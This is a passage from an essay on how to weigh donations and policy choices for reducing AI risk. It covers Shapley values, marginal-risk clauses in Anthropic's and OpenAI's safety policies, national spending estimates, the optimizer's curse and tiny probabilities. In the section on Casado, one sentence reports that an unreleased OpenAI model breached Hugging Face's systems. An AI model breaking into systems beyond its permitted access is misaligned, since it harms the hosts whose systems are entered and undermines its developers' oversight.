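The rule of matching shares to probabilities applies to all the resources each future will ever receive, and much of the money for late AGI will come later. Suppose the community has $100 million now and expects another $300 million that can only help if AGI is late. If the probability of early AGI is 30%, the rule assigns it $120 million of the $400 million total. That is more than the community has today, so it should spend the whole $100 million on early AGI, even though late AGI is more than twice as likely. The exception is work for late AGI that has to start now, such as training an adviser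 who will need ten years to become senior.

A donor could also keep the money until the forecast improves. In the table of three interventions, with early AGI at 30%, funding training now removes 0.035 basis points per $1 million, while a donor who first learned for certain which future was coming would always remove 0.05. But if the donor learns only when AGI arrives, company governance can no longer help, and waiting removes 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.035, the same as funding training now, even assuming that training loses nothing by starting late. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to clear up before the events are upon us, which makes waiting for certainty a poor plan. Partial news, such as one of the leading companies starting to fall behind, could still help.

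Formal models can account for both the growth of invested money and the risk of spending it too late. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* describes a model in which a single funder controls all the community's money for AI risk and chooses how much to spend each year on research and on influence to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Such a schedule suits a foundation that dominates its field better than it suits someone giving a few thousand dollars. If a small donor funds a policy fellowship that the foundation would have paid for anyway, the gift frees the foundation's money for its next choice, and the donor has to work out which future that choice is meant for.

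## When should one look at the total effect instead?

A marginal calculation goes wrong if it assumes other people won't respond when they will. For example, a small gift to a policy fellowship might free a foundation's money for something else. A group can also choose badly even when each member calculates their own marginal effect correctly, because each contribution may make little difference even if together they make a large one.

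### When one gift displaces another

Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to the fellowship. Without that gift the foundation would have given $50,000, which it now spends on work half as valuable per dollar. Measured in dollars of fellowship funding, the donor's effect is:

$100,000 − $50,000 + (0.5 × $50,000) = $75,000

A gift can also attract money. If the $100,000 leads the foundation to add $40,000 that it would have spent on work half as valuable per dollar as the fellowship, the effect is $100,000 + $40,000 − $20,000 = $120,000. But if the foundation takes the $40,000 from work one and a half times as valuable, the effect is $100,000 + $40,000 − $60,000 = $80,000. A donor who sets up a matching offer should ask where the money it attracts would otherwise have gone.

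Donors who understand displacement may start waiting for each other. Suppose two donors both want the fellowship to run, and each also has a favourite project the other doesn't care about. Each would rather the other paid for the fellowship. If both hold back, the fellowship closes, and if both pay without talking, the second gift may add very little.

They can avoid this by telling each other their plans and agreeing on what share each will give. A foundation can also commit in advance to a fixed sum, whatever small donors give. A small donor's next dollar then adds to the budget instead of replacing a dollar from the foundation. A pooled fund removes the problem among its members because one manager decides for all of them, though the fund can still displace money from other donors.

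Groups that raise money have a similar problem. Suppose three groups each spend $500 on events, and a donor gives $1,000 to AI policy only after meeting all three. Each group can truthfully report that the donor would not have given the $1,000 without its $500. Yet together they spent $1,500 to raise $1,000, and AI policy would have gained more if they had given it the $1,500 directly. No group can discover this by asking what would happen if it alone stopped. Adding up their reports would also credit them with raising $3,000, when the donor gave only $1,000.

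### Dividing the credit

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a result so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine the contributors joining a project one at a time. Record how much each adds on joining, then average over every order in which they could have joined. With n contributors:

Shapley value of a person = (1/n!) × sum over all orders of (value once the person joins − value just before)

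If a project worth 1 unit succeeds when at least two of Ana, Ben and Chloe contribute, whoever joins second completes it. The three can join in six orders, and each person comes second in two of them, so each has a Shapley value of 2/6, or one third.

| Who contributes | Counterfactual effect of each contributor | Shapley value of each contributor |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0 | 1/3 |
| Only two | 1 | 1/2 |
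| Only one | 0 | 0 |

When all three contribute, removing any one of them would not have changed the result, so each one's counterfactual effect is zero, even though the project succeeded because of them. When only two contribute, each one's counterfactual effect is the whole unit, so their effects add up to twice what they achieved.

Sempere thinks that people should try to maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual effect. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus independently, so neither had a counterfactual effect on whether it existed, which seems like a strange conclusion. The same problem arises with harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and the first copy is enough to do all the damage, each can say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Each person's Shapley value is a tenth of the damage.

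His more practical argument is about choosing projects. Suppose twenty people can either work together on a project worth 100 units, which fails if any of them is missing, or work separately on projects worth 10 units each. Someone who expects the other nineteen to join compares 100 with 10 and joins too. If all twenty do this, they produce 100 units instead of the 200 they could have produced separately. Their Shapley values are 5 units each in the joint project and 10 each outside it, so they would work separately if they maximised Shapley value. The three fundraising groups would also stop, since $333 of credit doesn't justify spending $500.

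But now suppose nineteen people have already joined and can't leave. The twentieth can either complete a project worth 100 units or produce 10 units elsewhere. If this person compares an equal share of the project, 5 units, with the 10, they will leave, and the total will be 90 units lower than if they had stayed.

Voters face a version of the same choice. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth $10 billion to the public, and one of her 10 million supporters has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. That person's vote has an expected value of $10,000. If the voter first divides the $10 billion among all 10 million supporters, each share is $1,000, and multiplying that by one in a million gives a tenth of a cent, too little to make voting worthwhile for almost anyone.

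Multiplying the Shapley value by a probability discounts the vote twice, because the Shapley value is already an average over the orders in which a vote does or doesn't complete the majority. But the undiscounted $1,000 is still the wrong number to act on. Each supporter's share of a victory is $1,000 whether the polls predicted a tie or a landslide, while the chance of casting the deciding vote differed by a factor of about 10,000 between American states in 2008.

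The two measures agree when a person knows nothing about the others. In a random order, Ana is equally likely to have nobody, one person or two people ahead of her, so her Shapley value is the chance that her contribution is pivotal if she considers every number of other contributors equally likely. If she instead thinks Ben and Chloe each have an independent 90% chance of contributing, her chance of being pivotal is 18%. If Ben has promised to contribute and Chloe has refused, it is 100%.

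Shapley values are useful for splitting a prize, assigning blame, or deciding how much of a joint success each charity should claim when fundraising. They are a poor guide to what a person should do next. For example, if a job is worth 100 units and has three equally good applicants who would otherwise do nothing useful, the employer's Shapley value is 75 and each applicant's is 8.33. But an applicant who knows the other two will apply changes nothing by applying.

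Sempere's best examples for Shapley values involve people who could choose together. Twenty people who can talk to each other don't need to divide the total among themselves, because they can compare 100 units with 200 directly. The mistake was to treat the other nineteen people's choices as fixed when they could still be persuaded.

### Judging an AI developer by the risk it adds

AI companies use marginal reasoning about harm. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a baseline, and absolute risk as the total. A developer might compare the help its model gives a would-be bomb-maker with the help available from a search engine. If the model adds nothing, withholding it doesn't make anyone safer. GovAI considers this approach generally sensible. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry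 body, likewise regards company safety frameworks as most valuable for models that add risk beyond what existing tools pose.

In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, Martin Casado (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, uses marginal risk to argue that governments should go beyond existing rules for computer systems only once they understand what new risks AI adds to those systems. He points out that many people called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been used for years with little effect on security threats. He also saw no meaningful example of deepfakes swaying the 2024 US election. He thinks rules written for imagined risks waste effort and can weaken security.

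Some academics hold a more moderate version of this view. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) discusses a 2024 article whose seventeen authors wanted research on AI's marginal risk in each area of concern, and a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to undo. Casper and his co-authors agree that evidence is indispensable but think too high a standard prevents governments from collecting it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. Casper and his co-authors also found that five of the article's authors had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose.

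That conflict of interest is a reason to check the argument, but it doesn't refute it. Casado's demand for evidence is reasonable for rules that would be costly and hard to reverse, though it is a weak objection to rules that would produce the evidence, such as a duty to report incidents. His examples are also dated. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that by August 2026 OpenAI had determined that one unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that another might have reached a critical level of hacking ability.

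Casado compares AI with the computer systems that came before it. Some developers instead compare a new model with other companies' AI models, which changes the marginal risk they find. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers don't use either consistently. A post-AI baseline rises with every release. If each release may add 0.1 percentage points of risk to the baseline, a company can add one percentage point in ten releases, and its competitors can do the same. A company can also split an increase that exceeds the limit across several releases.

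Having several developers makes this worse. Estimates of the number at the frontier range from three to ten. If each of ten developers adds half a percentage point of existential risk and considers anything under one point acceptable, all ten will continue, and together they will add about five points.

Overlapping risks make each developer's part look even smaller. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a dangerous system, and the chance of catastrophe is 10% if at least one does.

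| Developers still working | Chance that someone builds the system | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 99.2% | 9.92% |
| Two | 96% | 9.6% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Any one developer can truthfully claim to add only 0.32 percentage points. Three such contributions add up to less than one point, but stopping all three developers would remove nearly ten. The ten people who release copies of a model are in the same situation.

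The 0.32 points is still the right figure for a developer that can't influence the other two. If that developer also does safety research that the others use, its presence might lower the risk, and some people at AI companies justify their work this way. But a developer can influence the others by sharing safeguards, supporting regulation, or agreeing to stop if the others do. A government that regulates all three can remove the entire 9.92 points.

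### Where company policies use this reasoning

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its catastrophic risk policy. The earlier version included a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic made this split because, it argues, if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

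Anthropic may now use a "marginal risk analysis", which takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", as part of its case for proceeding. If it does so when it judges industry-wide risk to be high, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', what role the comparison played in the decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the decision needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, as well as from the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total risk.

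These conditions make the reasoning easier to criticise, but they don't change the incentive. The reasoning depends on the word "unavoidably". Other developers' risks are unavoidable for a company with no influence over them, but Anthropic's policy includes trying to influence them.

OpenAI's policy has a similar exception. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI normally won't deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. But it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets four conditions: OpenAI must confirm that the risk landscape has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective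 level.

The judgement about overall risk is itself a marginal test. All three developers in the table above could pass it, since none adds more than a third of a percentage point. The admission is more useful, because regulators and competitors can learn from it that standards are slipping. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the exception may change.

### Commitments that depend on competitors

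Anthropic has also made promises that apply only in certain competitive situations. If it is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

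The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic has largely replaced firm commitments with arguments that it considers reasonable. The person who led the rewrite replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was always free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. This reply addresses the charge of breaking a promise better than the worry about safety.

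Conditional promises can still lower risk by more than unilateral ones. Here are invented figures for two companies that could each adopt costly safeguards.

| Who adopts the safeguards | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| Neither company | 10% |
| One company | 9% |
| Both companies | 2% |

A company that adopts the safeguards alone pays their full cost and removes one percentage point of risk. If both companies adopt them, each pays the same cost and together they remove eight points. A promise to match the other company's safeguards could therefore be worth much more than a decision to act alone. But if each company waits for proof that the other has acted, neither will act. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its scenarios applies.

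This suggests that a donor could fund work that a company-by-company calculation would undervalue, such as a scheme that lets each company verify the other's safeguards. If the scheme raises the chance of a joint agreement by one percentage point, it does as much good as a campaign that raises the chance of one company acting alone by eight points.

Anthropic's policy doesn't stop it from holding back in other situations. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the two-company example, such a step removes one point if the competitor ignores it and eight if the competitor follows.

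### What a whole country should spend

A national government controls far more than one company does, so it has to decide how much to spend in total. Jones (2025) tries to answer this for the United States in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* He compares AI with Covid-19, when Americans reduced economic activity by about 4% of a year's GDP to limit a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

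US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person of about $85,000. Jones reasons that if the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5 to 10% of income each year to avoid it could be worthwhile. This range is an upper limit because it assumes the spending removes the whole risk.

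His model adds an estimate of how effective the money is. An average American divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, which strikes at the end of a fixed period. Spending x lowers the risk to:

δ(x) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1%, φ is one half and the period is ten years. Jones sets α so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. He puts no value on future generations.

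| Case | Best share of GDP to spend each year, according to Jones |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| $5 million per life instead of $10 million | 8.3% |
| Danger 20 years away instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Future people count, equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn assumptions. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of all runs, it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

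These percentages seem too high for the assumptions behind them. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed. Spending a year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, removes half of that removable part, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars work slightly better than the average, but they still return only about 40 cents each. The 15.8% in the January 2025 version of the model appears to come from calculating the reduction in risk from ten years of spending but weighing it against only one year of consumption. In a later book chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers.

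Jones's value of $10 million per life supports a simpler test. Removing one basis point of risk to 340 million Americans prevents 34,000 expected deaths, worth $340 billion, so by this test the government should fund any project that does it for less. Jones's baseline implies a price above $800 billion, which fails. But the study commissioned by SoGive put the median price of technical safety research at $26.7 million per basis point. If the first few billion dollars of federal money bought reductions at anything close to that price, the benefits would far exceed the cost. The optimal budget therefore depends mostly on how effective the spending is, which Jones assumes rather than measures.

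Even a perfect estimate of the optimal budget wouldn't tell a donor where to give. The government has to decide how far down the list of projects to go, while a donor wants the best project that still lacks money. A government following this test would keep spending until the next basis point cost about $340 billion. A donor who can buy one for $26.7 million would waste nearly all the money by paying the government's price, which is more than 12,000 times as high. Large budgets also use up the cheapest opportunities, as the rising price of a vote in the Bores race showed on a much smaller scale.

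If the government spent 1% of GDP, or roughly $290 billion a year, it would probably fund much of what donors fund now, so their gifts would mostly displace federal money. Until then, a donor persuaded by Jones could pay for a campaign to get the budget approved. Its cost-effectiveness would depend on ΔP, which his model doesn't supply. Suppose a federal programme would remove 5 basis points of risk. A $100,000 campaign that raises its chance of approval by 0.1 percentage points costs $20 million per basis point. If the campaign raises the chance by only 0.01 points, it costs $200 million per basis point.

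### Choosing the unit of decision

A workable rule is to evaluate together all the actions that the decision-maker controls or reliably coordinates. If a developer plans twelve model updates in a year, each adding 0.05 percentage points of risk, it should judge the plan by the total of 0.6 points, because it controls all twelve. Dividing the same changes into 24 updates wouldn't make the plan safer. A regulator should consider every developer its rules affect, but count a developer abroad only if the rules would change what that developer does.

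"Reliably" is a matter of degree. In the two-company example, suppose one company thinks there is a 20% chance that its competitor will copy its safeguards, and that otherwise the competitor will do nothing. The expected reduction in risk from adopting the safeguards is then 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.4 percentage points. Using one point would ignore the chance that the competitor copies them, and using eight would assume that it certainly will. The 20% should exclude any chance that the competitor would have adopted the safeguards anyway.

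People can also make the unit too large. A donor who reasons that "if everyone like me gave, the campaign would win" is counting gifts that other people will make or withhold regardless of what the donor does.

Two people looking at the same campaign can therefore need different calculations. When Neyman publicly recommended donating to Bores, he had to consider every donation his post would cause. If 50 readers each gave $7,000 because of it, he had to estimate what $350,000 would achieve, including whether the last donations would win fewer votes than the first and what the readers would otherwise have funded. A reader deciding whether to follow his advice controlled only $7,000 and had to estimate what it would add to the others' donations.

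## How far can such small and uncertain numbers be trusted?

On Neyman's launch-day figures, that reader's $7,000 would lower existential risk by about 1 in 6 million, which is a 1 in 1,200 chance of changing the election multiplied by the 1 in 5,000 reduction in risk he expected from a win. There are three reasons to distrust such a number. The donation may look good only because someone overestimated its effect. It may do harm. And even if the estimate is right, a chance this small might be the wrong thing to act on. More data would help with the overestimate, but it wouldn't settle whether a 1 in 6 million chance is worth acting on.

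### The optimizer's curse

A donor who compares many options and funds the one with the highest estimate will usually have overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect. In its simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and an analyst estimates each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is 0.85 too high on average. With 30 equally good options, the highest estimate would be about 2 too high.

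The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values get further apart. When they are one unit apart, it is 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction of the 0.22 they first printed. The analyst then picks the best option 73% of the time. At three units apart, the disappointment is 0.07.

The optimizer's curse makes the donor too optimistic about what the chosen option will achieve. But as the statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the donor may still have chosen the best option available.

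Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. It moves each estimate towards what options of that kind usually achieve, and moves noisy estimates further. Cost-effectiveness can vary by factors of ten, so the correction is easiest to work out in orders of magnitude, where one unit is a factor of ten. Let τ be the standard deviation of true cost-effectiveness across the options, and σ the standard deviation of the error in an estimate. If both follow normal distributions on this scale, the corrected estimate keeps this share of its distance from the average:

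k = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 0.5 and σ is 1, k is 0.25 / 1.25, or one fifth. Neyman claimed that a donation to Bores was 25 times as effective as one to standard AI safety charities, a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude. If those charities are average, the corrected difference is a fifth of that, or 0.28 orders of magnitude, which makes the median about 1.9 times the average. There is an 80% chance that the true figure is between 0.5 and 7 times the average, and about a 27% chance that the donation is worse than the average option.

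| Spread of true cost-effectiveness (τ) | Corrected median if σ is 0.5 | Corrected median if σ is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.9 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 5 times | 1.9 times |
| 1 | 13 times | 5 times |

A σ of 1 isn't especially pessimistic for this donation. Dickens's 50% interval for the cost of a percentage point implies a σ of about 0.76 for the election side alone, without counting uncertainty about the value of a win.

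The value of τ is harder to defend, because nobody observes the true values whose spread it measures. Someone who thinks a few AI safety projects do most of the good should use a large τ, which corrects the estimate of 25 only mildly, but if they think most projects are about equally useful, they should use a small τ and expect almost nothing from the same estimate. The full correction would also count the same doubt twice if Neyman had already lowered his figure because it looked too good.

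The correction can change the order of the options when some estimates are more reliable than others, but never when every estimate is equally noisy and the options come from the same group. Suppose a second option looks only 5 times as good as the average, with a σ of 0.25 and τ still at 0.5. It keeps four fifths of its distance from the average on a log scale and ends up 3.6 times as good as the average, ahead of the donation that looked 25 times as good. A reader of *The optimizer’s curse and wrong-way reductions* worries about this when people compare AI safety research with cash transfers to poor households, whose short-term benefits are much better known.

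The best way to handle the curse is to correct the estimates for it and still choose the option with the highest corrected estimate. The correction matters more for how much the donor is willing to give up than for which option they choose. A policy researcher might risk a future government job for a donation 25 times as good as the alternative, but not for one 1.9 times as good.

### When the effect could be harmful

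Shrinking an estimate towards the average assumes that the average option does some good, and political work may not. An action that could go either way has a net effect of:

net effect = P(helps) × size of the help − P(harms) × size of the harm

Suppose a campaign for a testing law has a 6% chance of making things better by 10 units and a 3% chance of making them worse by 15. Its expected effect is 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 units. If the chance of harm is 5% instead, the expected effect is −0.15. An error of two percentage points, which nobody could rule out, can therefore make a harmful campaign look beneficial.

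A campaign can do harm in several ways. It may provoke opponents into spending more, as Neyman allowed for in the Bores race. It may tie AI safety to one party, as 80,000 Hours warned, leading the other to repeal the law when it takes power. A badly drafted rule may occupy a safety team with paperwork, exempt the most dangerous models, and still leave legislators believing that they have dealt with the problem. Opponents' spending becomes visible within months, but polarisation may take years to appear, so early evidence about a campaign is likely to make it look better than it is.

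The same doubt applies to the benchmark for comparing donations. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* counts only the benefits of technical safety research when estimating its price. Its author isn't sure that the AI safety community has done more good than harm, since warnings that AI would be powerful may have encouraged people to build it. The rationality community, an online movement closely tied to early AI safety work, was involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If there is an 80% chance that the field lowers risk and a 20% chance that it raises risk by the same amount, its net effect is 60% of the benefits-only estimate, and the median price rises from $26.7 million per basis point to about $44.5 million.

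*Thresholds* lists three ways a funder can respond to the risk of doing harm. The funder can choose work that is hard to misuse, such as interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model. They can accept some chance of harm and include it in the expected value. Or they can conclude that everyone already knows AI is powerful, so more publicity adds little harm. This last argument is a good one for a donor today, whatever the movement's past effect was, because it is about the marginal effect.

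### Cluelessness and unawareness

In a 2016 paper on cluelessness, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished unpredictable effects that cancel out in expectation from those that don't. A briefing might make a legislator miss a train, which changes whom she meets and perhaps who is alive in 200 years. There is no reason to expect those changes to be bad rather than good, so they don't affect the estimate. Other effects are harder to handle because there are systematic reasons to expect both good and bad results, and no obvious way to weigh them. A strict American law might prevent a reckless release, or it might let a less careful foreign developer take the lead.

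Anthony DiGiovanni has argued since 2025 that all large-scale altruistic choices are hard in this way. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out three premises:

- To prefer action A to action B on impartial grounds, a person needs reason to expect that an idealised version of themselves, who could add up all the consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- If the person's picture of the consequences is coarse enough, they have no reason to expect this of A or of B, or to call the two equal.
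- Everyone's picture of the total consequences is that coarse, partly because there are possible outcomes that nobody has thought of.

He concludes that, on impartial grounds, nobody is justified in preferring any action to any other, or in preferring to do nothing. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, are unaffected.

An earlier post in the series, *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), replaces the single expected value with a range that covers every reasonable way of filling in the gaps. Suppose a campaign ranges from 30 units worse than the alternative to 50 units better across these ways. If nothing favours one of them over another, DiGiovanni thinks the campaign and the alternative can't be compared. He also rejects the idea that unknown good and bad effects cancel. Discovering one new consideration should change what a person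 expects of those still undiscovered, so the two sides can't be assumed to balance.

The most common reply is that people should act on their best guess. Suppose a donor thinks a law is 55% likely to help and 45% likely to do equal harm. The law's expected benefit is then a tenth of what it would be if it were certain to help. On this view, the law is still worth supporting if it is cheap enough to promote, so a person's judgement only has to be slightly better than chance.

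DiGiovanni answers that good forecasters have shown skill on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has direct evidence that judgements about total consequences are better than chance. The considerations people think of may also be a biased sample, for instance because they notice the interesting ones. He doesn't accept that having to choose settles the matter, because it doesn't supply a reason for either option. The dispute is therefore over whether any evidence supports 55% rather than 45%.

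Some replies in a 2026 essay competition question how far DiGiovanni's argument extends. *The Train to Arbitraryland* finds no clear line between problems where a best guess can be trusted and those where a person must suspend judgement. DiGiovanni draws the line where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about missing details, though people could disagree about which choices are arbitrary. *One counterexample is enough* attacks his first premise. It argues that someone who learns of a relevant new factor should add it to their model. But the premise would require them to first compare the consequences of adding it with those of leaving it out, and they can't do that without the revised model.

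The best-guess reply works well for nearby effects, such as whether a new reporting law will make companies report incidents, because earlier laws provide evidence. The reply is much less convincing for the law's effect on the next thousand years. A donor could count only the nearby effects, but DiGiovanni notes that this arguably favours causes with near-term benefits over reducing existential risk. A donor who makes best guesses about everything has to keep looking instead for overlooked considerations that could reverse the answer.

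This problem affects narrower choices less. Two campaigns for the same law share nearly all their unknown consequences, so a donor can rank them by ΔP without knowing how valuable the law is. The donor still needs to know whether the law is good, because if it is harmful, the campaign more likely to get it passed is the worse one.

### Whether very small chances should count

Even if the estimate is accurate and the effect is positive, a chance of 1 in 6 million might seem too small to act on. A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows why. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days of life in return for your wallet. If there is even one chance in a quadrillion that he will do it, handing over the wallet has an expected value of a thousand happy days, yet most people think doing so would be foolish. *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, an interview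 with the philosopher Petra Kosonen, describes such cases as the motive for probability discounting, the policy of ignoring tiny probabilities.

Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) argues for treating very small probabilities as zero, however large the payoff. It points to gambles in which people who always maximise expected utility will almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

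Refusing such gambles has drawbacks too. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and lower the probability by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living beyond that night.

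Every trade looked like an improvement, yet the last ticket looks far worse than the first. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to value such prospects must accept one of three things:

- recklessness, which gives up any certain good for a tiny enough chance of a big enough one
- timidity, which sometimes refuses a slight drop in probability however much the payoff grows
- non-transitivity, on which A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

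Timidity is harder to accept than it sounds. Imagine a machine with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An upgrade makes it save 10,000, except that in 1% of the cases where it would have worked, it saves only 999. That is clearly an improvement. After a thousand such upgrades, each multiplying the main payoff by ten and saving one fewer life in the same rare failure, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory can rank the original machine at least as high as the final one, even though every upgrade improved it.

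Hayden Wilkinson defended following expected value in 2022, largely by describing what its critics have to accept. One of his arguments is that their choices would have to depend on distant events that nobody can affect. A donor might need to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt before choosing a charity. Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar problem about remote galaxies, but they think chasing tiny chances of enormous payoffs also has serious problems, and they don't treat the paradox as solved.

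A donor can ask whether political donations fall into this class without solving the problem. Kosonen mentions two historical thresholds below which a chance could be ignored. Buffon's was 1 in 10,000, about the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, and Condorcet's was 1 in 144,768. Neyman's April estimate for a $3,500 donation, a little over 0.01 percentage points, is about equal to Buffon's threshold and well above Condorcet's. It is about 17 orders of magnitude larger than the chance on the devil's last ticket. People who take part in elections generally don't treat chances of that size as negligible, since a single vote is usually much less likely to decide the result.

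The chance that the donation prevents an existential catastrophe is much smaller. Multiplying 0.01 percentage points by 2 basis points gives about 1 in 50 million, far below both thresholds. So whether the rule ignores the donation depends on whether the outcome is described as winning a primary or preventing a catastrophe. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to all such rules because people who use them will act differently depending on how someone describes the possibilities.

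Barrington adds that they become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. That would leave a donor unable to choose. At the median price, spending $7,000 on technical safety research lowers existential risk by 1 in 38 million. This is also below the thresholds, so the rule would value both donations at zero. Yet people do guard against chances of this size by wearing seat belts and helmets, a comparison that *Some thoughts on fanaticism* repeats. An American's risk of dying on a ten-mile drive is very roughly 1 in 8 million.

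The case for the donation also doesn't need an astronomical payoff. If an existential catastrophe would kall all 8 billion people now alive, a 1 in 6 million reduction in risk saves about 1,300 of them in expectation. Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, assumes that $10,000 spent on malaria prevention saves 2.5 lives. She deliberately uses a cautious estimate for AI safety, assuming that the same $10,000 reduces risk by 1 in 10 billion. That saves less than one living person in expectation, so AI safety beats malaria prevention only if future generations count. Neyman's figure is more than 2,000 times as high as hers per dollar. Whether the donation resembles Pascal's mugging depends more on which estimate is closer to the truth than on how to treat small probabilities.

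Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a very small probability, which is a better reason for caution. We can use past elections to distinguish a 1 in 1,200 chance of changing a result from a 1 in 100,000 chance, but we have nothing comparable to distinguish a 1 in 5,000 effect on existential risk from a 1 in 50,000 effect. This isn't a good reason to use zero, though, because zero is also a precise number without evidence. Correcting the estimate towards a typical value, as with the optimizer's curse, accounts for the same doubt without ruling the option out.

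### One person's chance or the whole effort's

Kosonen also questions whether a threshold should apply to each person's chance of making a difference. Suppose an asteroid is approaching and 200,000 people each have a cheap interceptor with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of stopping it. If they all used Buffon's threshold, nobody would launch, even though launching every interceptor would almost certainly stop the asteroid. She therefore thinks people should consider the chance that the whole effort makes a difference. On her cautious assumptions, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 100,000.

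A reader of *Summary*, a forum post about Kosonen's paper, objects that a person doesn't choose what everyone else does. The reader is right when it comes to estimating the size of an effect, and a donor who credits $7,000 with the work of $1 billion is treating too many people's choices as one decision. Kosonen's argument is stronger as a case against having any threshold. Judging each interceptor by its expected value gives the right answer without a threshold, because a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving 8 billion people is worth a cheap launch.

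Someone who still wants a threshold could apply it to a policy instead of a single decision, as the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2022) suggests. Small chances add up, as in Parfit's example of the nuclear engineers. A donor who supports 50 candidates over a lifetime, and raises each one's chance of winning by 0.08 points, has about a 4% chance of deciding at least one election, well above any proposed threshold. Someone who gives only once can't use this argument unless they belong to a group that has made the decision together.

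### Working with uncertain numbers

Ranges are better than single values because they show how little a comparison may establish. *Thresholds* estimates that technical safety research costs between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion per basis point. If that is a 90% interval, its standard deviation is about 0.86 orders of magnitude. If Neyman's $4.25 million estimate for the Bores donation has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude, and the errors are independent, the chance that the donation was cheaper per basis point than technical research is only about 73%, before any correction for the optimizer's curse. But each end of a range is also a judgement, and readers may mistake a guess for data when it is presented as a careful interval.

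Sensitivity analysis finds the inputs on which the choice depends. Here are some changes to Neyman's launch-day calculation, one at a time.

| Change | Price per basis point |
|---|---|
| None | $4.25 million |
| Opponents cancel half the effect instead of 10% | $7.7 million |
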